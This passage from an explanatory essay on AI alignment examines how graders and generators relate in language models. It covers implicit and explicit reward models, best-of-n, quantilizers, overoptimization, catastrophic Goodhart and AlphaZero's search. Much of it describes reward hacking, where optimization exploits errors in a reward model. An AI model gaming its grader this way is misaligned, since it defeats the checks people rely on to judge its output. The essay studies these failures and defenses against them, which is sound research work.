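The result limits what we can conclude from the correspondence that Blondel and colleagues proved between scores for whole texts and scores for next tokens. Every whole-text score has matching next-token scores, but computing them may take too much computation for any practical network. In the formula example, a generator that sampled exactly from the reward-tilted distribution would need soft values that depend on how many solutions remain. A grader doesn't need those values, because it scores only one finished solution at a time.

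Models can avoid the limit by giving up something else. An energy-based model, which scores whole texts, can represent the distribution but may be slow to sample from. A lookup table can store the answers but becomes enormous. A model with hidden intermediate text can generate texts that an ordinary compact model can't, but a given text becomes hard to score. For instance, the model could write a random solution, then write a formula that the solution satisfies, and show only the formula. Every formula it shows has a solution, but an observer who sees only the formula may be unable to tell whether the model could have written it.

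Writing out reasoning before an answer also helps because, as *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) notes, enough intermediate steps extend what autoregressive models can compute. But a chain of thought of polynomial length provides only a polynomial amount of computation, so if the assumption behind the theorem holds, the model can't use one to solve every formula a user might give it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary text may contain few such puzzles. Lin and colleagues found that energy-based models predicted real text worse than comparable autoregressive models did. They then multiplied a trained autoregressive model's probabilities by the exponential of a learned score, which gives the same form as the reward-tilted distribution. This made predictions slightly but consistently better on encyclopedia articles, restaurant reviews and news, so the score captured a little about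 whole texts that the autoregressive model had missed.

### What these results assume

All of these results depend on unproved assumptions. It is not known whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equaled NP, a learner could efficiently convert an evaluator into an approximate generator, so Naor's result requires at least that P and NP differ. The signature example needs the stronger assumption that forging signatures is infeasible. Lin and colleagues assume that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve all problems in NP. Kearns and colleagues assume that such circuits cannot solve all the corresponding counting problems, which follows from Lin and colleagues' assumption because anyone who can count a formula's solutions can tell whether it has any.

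The examples point in both directions, so neither generating nor evaluating is easier in general. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao asks a slightly different question that is closer to the dispute about graders. Evaluating a piece of Beethoven's music would mean estimating how likely Beethoven was to write it, while appreciating it, in Xiao's sense, means predicting whether a particular listener will like it. Xiao proves that if learning to appreciate is hard in general, then learning to create is hard too, as long as some efficient process produces the examples. The theorem compares the two tasks over all small circuits, but for some specific families, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning to create is easy and learning to appreciate is hard.

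### A grader inside a policy that cannot find the answer

Language models trained on preferences allow a more direct test, because researchers can build two graders from the same model. An explicit reward model adds a layer that converts the model's internal representation of a finished answer into a number. For an implicit reward, researchers instead use the probabilities that the model and its prior assign to that answer. In 2024, Yong Lin, Skyler Seto and colleagues reported that implicit rewards learned by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) generalize less well than explicit ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

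Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can check answers without the model being able to find correct ones, even where finding a correct answer is harder than checking one. The two abilities might seem inseparable because the same probabilities that grade an answer also determine how often the model writes it.

Suppose the prior solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the policy is the prior with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by e (about 2.7) and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to one. At β = 1, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly 1 higher than every wrong answer, so the implicit reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. But the policy still solves the problem fewer than three times in a million attempts. In general, the policy can separate correct answers from wrong ones by a reward margin of δ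 without its chance of success rising by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

The proof constructs a distribution over whole answers, which a compact language model may be unable to reproduce exactly. A simpler policy shows how a step-by-step generator could get most of the same benefit. In this example, the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The prior lists the points in random order, then stops half the time and otherwise adds irrelevant text. The policy lists them in the same way but checks the finished list, stopping 90 percent of the time if the route works and 10 percent if it doesn't. At β = 1, the implicit reward is 0.59 for every finished route that works and −1.61 for every one that fails. The policy can therefore grade finished routes perfectly, although it has learned nothing about how to find one that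 works.

This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' theorem about ranking. They rank texts by raw probability, including texts that contain different formulas, while the implicit reward compares answers to a single prompt by their probability relative to the prior.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 networks for training and 200 for testing, each with ten points and at least one valid cycle. The models learned from pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On the test networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit reward model. But when the researchers had the policy write a route for each network, including those used in training, it produced no valid cycles.

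The failure shows that ordinary training can produce a good grader inside a policy that has not learned to produce what it grades. It does not demonstrate a computational barrier, since a conventional program can search every route through ten points in a moment. The result is mixed for the critic of shard theory, because the policy's probabilities contain an accurate evaluation of routes, but that evaluation does almost nothing to guide the policy to a good one. Shard theory expects values to provide that guidance.

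### The effect of rewording an answer

Razin and colleagues investigated what else might make an implicit reward a poor grader, if having to generate answers doesn't. They trained both kinds of grader from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, and others on a collection of solutions to mathematics problems. They then measured how often each grader scored the better of two answers higher, which guessing would do half the time.

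| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics answers from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

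For the second row, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The explicit graders were more accurate on these versions and on new chat answers. Their lead was largest across the two collections of mathematics answers, where the implicit graders fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than guessing. Razin and colleagues treat the move from one collection to the other as a change of wording within one subject. When the subject changed, the implicit graders did about as well as the explicit ones or better. Those trained on chat were almost ten points more accurate than the explicit graders on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

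A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the graders learned to prefer answers such as "In my view, the answer is yes" to answers such as "My judgement: no". Both the explicit and the implicit graders ranked these answers perfectly. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases that ended in words such as "certainly" and "nope". The explicit graders still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit graders were right only about 2 percent of the time, an almost complete reversal of the preference.

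The cause is how the two scores change during training. Training an explicit reward model to prefer one answer to another raises the scores of all answers whose internal representations are more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. These representations reflect meaning, so training that favors "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which must sum to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.3 each, "certainly" or "nope" with probability 0.1 each, and something else the rest of the time. Training raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "no" by 1. After rescaling, "yes" has a probability of 0.62 and "no" has 0.08, but "certainly" and "nope" have both fallen to 0.075. At β = 1, both have an implicit reward of −0.28, even though "certainly" agrees with the preferred answer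 and "nope" contradicts it.

Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general for one-token answers if training leaves the internal representations unchanged. On pairs of tokens that were absent from the training data, the implicit reward does no better than guessing, however good the representations are. It can do worse with longer answers. For example, if "certainly" is likely in the same places as "yes", training the model to write "yes" there can lower the score of "certainly" more than that of a contradictory answer. The representations did change in the experiments, so the proof doesn't exactly apply, but the results fit its prediction.

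The researchers also tested whether two other differences between the graders explained the gap in accuracy. An explicit reward model usually uses only the representation of the complete answer, whereas an implicit reward also depends on representations of unfinished text and subtracts the prior's log probability. The gap remained when they trained explicit graders on unfinished text or left the prior out of the implicit reward.

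They also tried asking a language model whether an answer was good, and used the probability that it said "Yes" as the score. After training, these graders were about as robust to rewording as the explicit reward models. So the weakness is specific to grading an answer by the probability that the model would write it. A model may represent two answers as having the same meaning and still give them very different implicit rewards.

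A biased generator's implicit reward scores every possible wording, so it reflects habits of expression as well as preferences, and the formula doesn't separate the two. For example, Omar might never say "vegetable casserole" because he always calls the dish "stew". His implicit reward would give "vegetable casserole" a low score, although he likes the dish just as much by either name.

### Other rewards from a model's own probabilities

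Newer training methods also use a model's probabilities as scores, but don't always compare them with a prior. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers models that write a chain of thought before answering a question with a known reference answer. A developer can insert the reference answer after the chain of thought and compute how likely the model was to write it, instead of waiting for the model to write the right answer. Chains of thought that make the reference answer more likely get a higher reward.

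Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward can fail on hard problems. Suppose one chain of thought raises that probability from one in a billion to one in a million. The reward rises by only about a millionth, so the model learns almost nothing. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, it rises by 6.9. In both versions, the model scores an answer it would almost never generate. But the model is given the reference answer, so the score doesn't show that it could have recognized that answer as correct by itself.

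*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces exact verification with learned verification for tasks that lack an adequate reference answer. Exact checks, such as running a program's tests, are reliable and a policy can't directly manipulate them, but a learned verifier may have neither advantage.

### Why a grader can be easier to learn than a policy

DPO trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Yet many of the strongest language models have come from a longer procedure, in which developers train a reward model and then use it to train the policy on answers the policy generates. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the longer procedure works better.

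The longer procedure's advantage can't come from the grader adding information about what people want, since the grader was trained only on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two procedures lead to the same best policy if the available graders correspond exactly to the available policies and training always finds the optimum.

They then compared the procedures on summaries of Reddit posts, keeping the starting model, the human comparisons and the training algorithm the same. In the direct version, they trained the policy on the comparisons with DPO. In the longer version, they first trained a reward model on the comparisons. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy to prefer the highest-ranked summary to the lowest. The longer version produced better summaries, as judged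 by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy that had already finished direct training, without any more human judgments. Its advantage in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers varied the amount of human data.

Their explanation is that a good grader is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, a grader only has to check whether a path reaches the exit without going through a wall. A few successful paths, each preferred to everything else, may be enough to learn this rule. A policy has to know which way to turn everywhere in the maze, and the comparisons may never cover most of it. If training tends to find simple graders first, the longer procedure only has to search policies that are good according to some simple grader, whereas direct training has to search all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but follow no simple rule elsewhere.

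Linguists reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes how Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step rules for building linguistic forms with simpler descriptions of what those rules seemed designed to achieve.

Swamy and colleagues add that rewards and next-token scores aren't equally easy to learn, even though they correspond exactly, because getting from a reward to the scores means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO adjusts the next-token scores even though it appears to learn a reward, so it still has to learn the more complicated thing, which in the maze is the turns.

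The researchers looked for evidence against this account. If grading summaries is simpler than writing them, a small grader should choose the best of several summaries nearly as well as a large one, and they found that it did. The longer procedure should also lose its advantage when grading is as complicated as writing, which they tested in two ways.

They first reduced the task to writing two-word summaries, which leaves very little to plan, and the longer procedure improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. Next, they returned to full summaries but graded them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. Grading perfectly by this measure requires knowing the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knows it can simply write it down. The longer procedure brought no improvement on this task.

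These results support the account, but the experiments cover only one kind of task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues describe their work as failing to falsify the hypothesis. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited human data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy everywhere without the grader.

### Where the two explanations disagree

Swamy and colleagues also measured how accurately the graders ranked new pairs of summaries. Explicit reward models were the most accurate, followed by scores based on the policy's log probabilities alone, then DPO's implicit rewards. They attribute the lower accuracy of the two policy-based scores to the difficulty of learning a policy. Razin and colleagues reject that explanation for implicit rewards, because their Hamiltonian-cycle policies became accurate graders without learning to generate cycles.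 They accept that a gap between generating and checking may explain why the longer procedure produces better policies, but they also suggest that direct training makes a policy rely too much on particular tokens.

The theorem about implicit rewards proves that a policy can be a good grader and a poor generator. That does not by itself settle Swamy and colleagues' claim, which is about how much data a learner needs to find a good grader. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is more relevant to that claim, since both kinds of grader learned well from the same 1,000 examples. But the networks were small and artificial, and the failed routes may have been easier to recognize than subtle faults in a summary.

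The tests by Swamy and colleagues don't cleanly separate the explanations either. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so sensitivity to particular tokens should do little harm there, and the longer procedure should lose its advantage under both explanations. The result for two-word summaries is harder to explain by token sensitivity alone, because Razin and colleagues' simplest proof of failure concerns single-token answers. But that test measured the quality of the policy's summaries, and a policy could write good two-word summaries even if its implicit reward ranked unfamiliar wordings badly.

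## Sampling from a preference compared with maximizing it

According to shard theory, values that steer a search are protected from the errors that a search for the highest score would find. We can use the reward-tilted distribution to calculate how strong this protection is and how quickly it weakens.

### A limit on how often a rare plan comes up

The best policy gives a plan the probability π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards that any plan can get. The numerator is then at most π0(x) exp(r_max/β). Z is the prior's average of exp(r/β), so it is at least exp(r_min/β). Dividing the first limit by the second gives

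π*(x) ≤ π0(x) exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

If Omar cooks from habit, he makes the misprinted recipe that would make everyone ill on one evening in a billion. He scores dishes from 0 to 10 by his sense of what "seems fine", and he mistakenly gives this one a 10. If he tilts his habits by these scores at β = 1, the recipe's probability rises by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000, so it stays below about 2.2 in 100,000. A cook who searches all possible recipes and makes the highest-scoring one is certain to make this one, provided no other recipe also scores 10.

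The recipe's probability gets close to the limit only if nearly everything else scores 0. If most of Omar's usual dishes score 7, Z is about e^7, and the probability is about 2 in 100 million.

But the limit applies only to a single plan in a single decision. An agent that makes 100,000 independent decisions, each with a 2.2 in 100,000 chance of disaster, has an 89 percent chance of at least one disaster. And if a million different misprints each have a prior probability of one in a billion, their combined prior probability is one in a thousand. Multiplying that by 22,000 gives 22, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1, and the chance of cooking one of them could be as high as 96 percent. The protection therefore depends on the total prior probability of all the plans that fool the grader.

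### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Developers often improve a language model's answers with best-of-n. They draw n answers from the model, score each one, and return the highest-scoring. If the misprint outscores everything else, best-of-n picks it whenever it is among the n ideas. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − π0(x))^n, or about one in 10 million with 100 ideas. A proof in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression as an upper limit on the probability of any output.

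Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another method, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to a maximizer. A quantilizer ranks plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the prior's probability, and picks at random from what remains. It therefore never multiplies a plan's probability by more than 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, explains that a quantilizer picking from the top 10 percent causes at most ten times the expected harm of acting on the prior, even if the scores ignore harm completely.

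Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a method multiplied some plan's probability by more than 1/q, a cost that fell only on that plan would break the guarantee. Within that limit, a method gets the highest expected score by giving the best-scoring plans as much probability as it can, as a quantilizer does.

The table compares the methods when the misprint scores 10 and every other recipe scores 0.

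| Method | Upper limit for a plan | Misprint, mild setting | Misprint, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-tilted distribution | π0(x) exp(10/β) | β = 1: 2.2 in 100,000 | β = 1/3: 99.99% |
| Best-of-n | 1 − (1 − π0(x))^n | n = 100: 1 in 10 million | n = 1 billion: 63% |
| Quantilizer | π0(x)/q | q = 0.01: 1 in 10 million | q = 1 in a billion: 100% |
| Exact maximizer | none | 100% | 100% |

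Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of the scores. If the misprint scored ten million instead of 10, they would be no more likely to pick it, but the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1 would put practically all its probability on it. Turner's blackboard scribbles would therefore defeat an agent that samples from the reward-tilted distribution. The limit in the first row helps only if the scores are also limited.

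The reward-tilted distribution and best-of-n are similar. Suppose Omar samples from the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1 by filtering his ideas according to their scores, as Nadia did. If his ordinary ideas all score 0, he keeps one in 22,000, so he goes through about 22,000 ideas for each dinner. The misprint is about as likely as it would be if he took the best of 22,000 ideas. Both methods protect him from the misprint because 22,000 is much less than a billion.

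All these methods rely on a prior that seldom produces disasters. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a prior drawn from human behavior. People who write a reward function may forget some failures, but they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is less confident and asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also warns that sampling from an ever smaller top fraction will seem to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where common actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

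### Searching against the generator's own reward

Now suppose that the preference is already in the generator, and an agent uses the generator's implicit reward, β log(π/π0), to search for better plans. If the search reaches the reward-tilted distribution for this reward at temperature β/k, it gives each plan a probability proportional to

π0(x) exp(k log[π(x)/π0(x)]) = π0(x) [π(x)/π0(x)]^k

When k is 1, this distribution is the generator itself. Larger values of k represent a harder search. If the generator is the best policy for a reward r at temperature β, then π(x)/π0(x) equals exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Raising this ratio to the power k gives exp(k r(x)/β), apart from a constant that the rescaling removes. Searching with the generator's own preference as the score is therefore the same as dividing β by k.

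Under her policy at β = 1, Nadia made the soufflé on 21 percent of evenings. A search with k = 2 gives her policy at β = 0.5, under which she makes it on 52 percent. The increase does no harm because her guests really do like the soufflé best. If every other recipe is scored 0, the probability of choosing Omar's misprint is 2.2 in 100,000 at k = 1, 33 percent at k = 2 and 99.99 percent at k = 3. As k grows further, the search approaches an exact maximizer of the implicit reward.

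An agent can get the same effect without meaning to search by applying one preference twice. If Omar's scores have already shaped his habits and he then filters his ideas by the same scores at the same temperature, he ends up at k = 2. Developers do something similar when they train a model against a grader and then use that grader to pick the best of many answers. If training has raised the misprint's probability to 2.2 in 100,000, taking the best of 1,000 answers raises it to about 2.2 percent.

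So sampling, with β kept large enough, is what protects the value from search. Building the value into the generator is not enough by itself. Turner would answer that an agent that understands this danger has a reason not to search so hard, but that claim is about what the agent foresees, which the distribution does not describe.

### The most probable translation

Translation models can be used to test what happens when k becomes very large. If the prior gives every text up to some maximum length the same probability, the formula reduces to π(x)^k, rescaled to sum to one. As k grows, the search converges on the single most probable text, called the mode.

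Finding the mode is normally impractical because there are too many possible translations to check. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to do it for an English-to-German test set of 2,169 sentences. Because adding a token to a partial translation can only lower its probability, their search could abandon any partial translation as soon as it was less probable than the best complete one found so far.

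The most probable translation, or mode, was an empty string for 51.8 percent of the sentences and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The modes scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Beam search, the usual method, scored 30.3 with ten beams, although it missed the mode for 57.7 percent of the sentences. With a larger and better model, the mode was still empty for 25.8 percent of sentences.

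An empty string can be the most probable output of a model that hardly ever produces one. Suppose a good translation has 20 words, and the model gives the best choice for each word a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 27,000, because the model divides its probability among a huge number of acceptable wordings. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping before the first word, the empty string is more probable than any of those wordings. A search for the most probable output will then return the empty string every time, even though sampling produces it only once in 10,000 translations.

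Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, conclude that the fault lies mainly in looking for the mode. They found that the model's distribution as a whole reproduces many statistics of real translations well, but the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Samples were closer to human translations in length and in the frequency of short word sequences, according to the summary in *Making the Most of your Model* (2024).

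Still, much of the damage comes from a bias toward short outputs. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the search to translations as long as the human one, and the most probable of these scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, likewise found that the most probable texts of a given length were more fluent and more relevant than the overall modes. But several kinds of degenerate mode persisted in LLaMA-7B, a general language model. Correcting a known flaw makes hard search safer, but the search can still find uncorrected ones.

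A model learns its log probabilities by imitating text, so they are not values in shard theory's sense. But the translation results support part of the theory's argument, that the numbers in a generator can guide sampling well and still be useless as a score to maximize.

### Moderate sharpening

Smaller values of k can improve a model's output. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled texts from language models in proportion to π(x)^4, without a grader or further training. Their procedure writes part of an answer, then repeatedly picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It accepts or rejects each rewrite by a rule that, given enough rewrites, produces texts in the intended proportions. In their experiments, this used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

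On a test of 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics solved 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling and 74.8 percent with this procedure. Reinforcement learning on similar problems brought the same model to 78.5 percent. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the sampling procedure did slightly better, solving 57.3 percent compared with 53.7 percent. Its answers also varied more, so it solved more mathematics problems than the reinforcement-trained model when both had several attempts.

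Low-temperature sampling, a simpler method, raises the probability of each next token to a power instead of the probability of the whole text. It solved 69.0 percent of the mathematics problems, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The two methods differ in how they treat unfinished texts. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the openings' total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, gives the first opening a 31 percent chance of being chosen. Squaring the probabilities of the four finished texts instead raises that chance to 57 percent. Sharpening whole texts therefore requires something like the soft value of an unfinished text.

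Karan and Du got the best results at a power of 4, and accuracy was fairly stable at powers above 2. They do not expect maximizing probability outright to work best. This is compatible with the translation results, since a generator's probabilities can be a useful guide to quality over a moderate range even if its most probable text is bad.

Later studies differ on how much sharpening helps. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, and it matched or beat the original procedure in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. But in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the original procedure on three newer models, and it added only 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on the same 500 mathematics problems. The gain was smaller partly because their ordinary sampling already used a low temperature. On the harder AIME competition problems,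 they found no consistent gain. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so sharpening may have made this flaw worse.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what reinforcement learning had added. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write answers, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its trained counterpart, they inserted the trained model's token. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered about 90 percent of the gain from training on the AIME problems. When they kept the trained model's opening word but otherwise inserted the original model's most likely token at points of disagreement, they recovered only about half of the gain. Sharpening can only amplify a generator's existing preferences, and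 training had changed those preferences in these few places.

### Overoptimization without a separate grader

Training can also push a preference too far, so that even ordinary samples get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels, then optimized answers against the second and tracked the first model's score. Too much optimization against an imperfect reward model can lower the true score, an effect known as overoptimization. The first model's score followed a smooth curve as optimization increased, with one form for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n.

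Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has no separate grader to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two similar methods avoid the problem when summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

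All three methods showed overoptimization. As the models moved further from the prior, their summaries first improved and then got worse. With small values of β, which allow large departures, the models were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the training data once. The largest model was the most resistant, and with one of the methods it showed little or no decline. A formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for reinforcement learning also fit these results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the prior, it predicts a quality of

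d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When both constants are positive, quality rises until log d equals a/b − 1 and falls after that.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little information the comparisons provide about most answers. Suppose a data set contains one comparison in which answer A beats B, another in which B beats A, and none that involve a third answer, C. If A and B are equally likely under the prior, the training objective requires only that the policy make them equally likely too. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B meets this requirement, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. In a small artificial task where the correct behavior was known, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

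The researchers note that "reward hacking" is not well defined for methods that have no separate reward model, and some of what they found may be ordinary overfitting. The results still count against a simple version of the claim about generators. These models only sampled their summaries, without searching for a high implicit reward, and they still got worse, because training had in effect already done that search.

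### Rare errors of enormous size

The usual defense against overoptimization is the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A bell curve is light-tailed because its extremes become rare much faster.

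Suppose that when Omar follows his habits, the chance that a dish's score exceeds t is 1/t², so the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed. He then makes a dish that scores more than a million about once in a trillion evenings. Now suppose he makes such a dish once in 100,000 evenings and otherwise cooks as before. His average score rises by at least 10, because he has a one in 100,000 chance of scoring more than a million. But the KL divergence from his old habits is only about 0.00015, because he hardly ever cooks differently. By aiming for still higher scores and making those dishes still less often, he can raise his average score as much as he likes while keeping the divergence as small as he likes.

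With light-tailed scores, this trick requires a large divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), a dish that scored more than a million would be so rare to begin with that making one once in 100,000 evenings would require a divergence of about 10.

If the enormous scores are all errors, Omar's higher average score brings no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite at every temperature, so there is no best policy.

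Quantilizers don't need Z to be finite, but heavy-tailed errors limit them too. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random among plans whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the plans' true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen plans falls back to that of the prior, because a plan with an extremely high score is almost always an ordinary plan with an extreme error. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then under suitable conditions both the KL-regularized policy and the threshold method can reach any level of true value.

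To see which case applies to language models, the researchers used two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model would score unusually high. Producing the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. These reward models therefore did not offer the gains at low divergence that the theorem describes. However, light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence about the errors, and the errors are probably not independent of true value.

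The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues suggest using a reward that is light-tailed or has an upper limit. An upper limit restores the bound on the reward-tilted distribution, but it does not reduce the number of bad plans that share the top score.

### Choosing among many answers

Best-of-n is a common way to use extra computation when a model answers a question, so its failures matter in practice. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze how these failures grow with n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Best-of-n never multiplies an answer's probability by more than n, so if the reward model's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers is ε², its average squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε². That means a typical error of at most ε√n. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with ε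 = 0.01 could be off by 0.1 when n is 100 and by the whole scale when n is 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate. But a small n may not produce any good answers to choose from, so the best n lies in between and can differ from one prompt to the next.

They propose changing the penalty. In place of KL divergence, they use the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of π(x)/π0(x) and so penalizes large ratios much more heavily. The best policy is then

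π(x) = π0(x) max(0, [r(x) − λ]/β)

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A plan's probability now rises in proportion to its reward above λ, and not exponentially. With rewards from 0 to 10 and β = 1, no plan can become more than 11 times as likely as it was under the prior, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty. The two values of β are not directly comparable, but the effect of a harder search is very different. Dividing β by 3 raises the limit from 11 to 31 with the new penalty, and from e^10 to e^30 with the old one. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n improved and then declined as n grew, while an algorithm that approximates the new policy did not decline.

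In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for best-of-n and a broad class of related methods, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, it can't recover. They also show that a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples comes very close to the reward-tilted distribution when scores are evenly spread, so the two can share the same turning point. They propose finding the turning point and stopping there, which requires some data on true quality.

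Another remedy is to penalize unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the scores of answers that look different from these. With this penalty, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. The penalty restores some of the prior's protection that is lost when n is large, but it may also reject an answer that is unusual because it is better.

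Similar problems arise with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a verifier choosing among candidate actions. The paper tested soft selection, which picks among 75 candidates with probabilities that rise with their scores, instead of always taking the top one. Without a verifier, the robot completed tasks safely 43.8 percent of the time. The better soft selection settings raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain because it ignored useful information in the scores. No single setting gave both the highest rate of safe completion and the fewest safety violations for every type of verifier error, so choosing how strongly to favor high scores requires some idea of how the verifier goes wrong.

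## How grading shapes the generator in AlphaZero and in people

Best-of-n selects among a generator's proposals without changing the generator. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built to play board games, also trains its generator to propose the moves that the selection process favored. Its generator and grader are separate outputs that researchers can read, so we can check whether the two end up ranking moves the same way. Psychologists have run a similar check on people by comparing the options that come to mind with the options people choose.

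### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's network, like the Leela chess network, has a policy that generates moves and a value that grades positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the program started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search made up of many short simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and steps through moves that the search has already explored. At each position, it takes the move with the highest

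Q(a) + c π0(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, π0(a) is the policy's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that have a high probability under the policy and few earlier simulations. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses the estimate to update Q for the moves that led there.

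After the search, AlphaZero picks its move according to how often the simulations took each one. Training pushes the policy toward each move's share of these visits and the value estimate toward the actual result of the game, as Sandmann and colleagues describe for Leela, which has the same design.

Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 1 percent, but the search likes what follows and spends 30 percent of its simulations there. Training then moves the policy's probability toward 30 percent. In similar positions later on, the network will propose the sacrifice readily, before any search has graded it. Past grading has become a present bias in the generator. (This is a form of amortized optimization.)

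### The distribution that the search approximates

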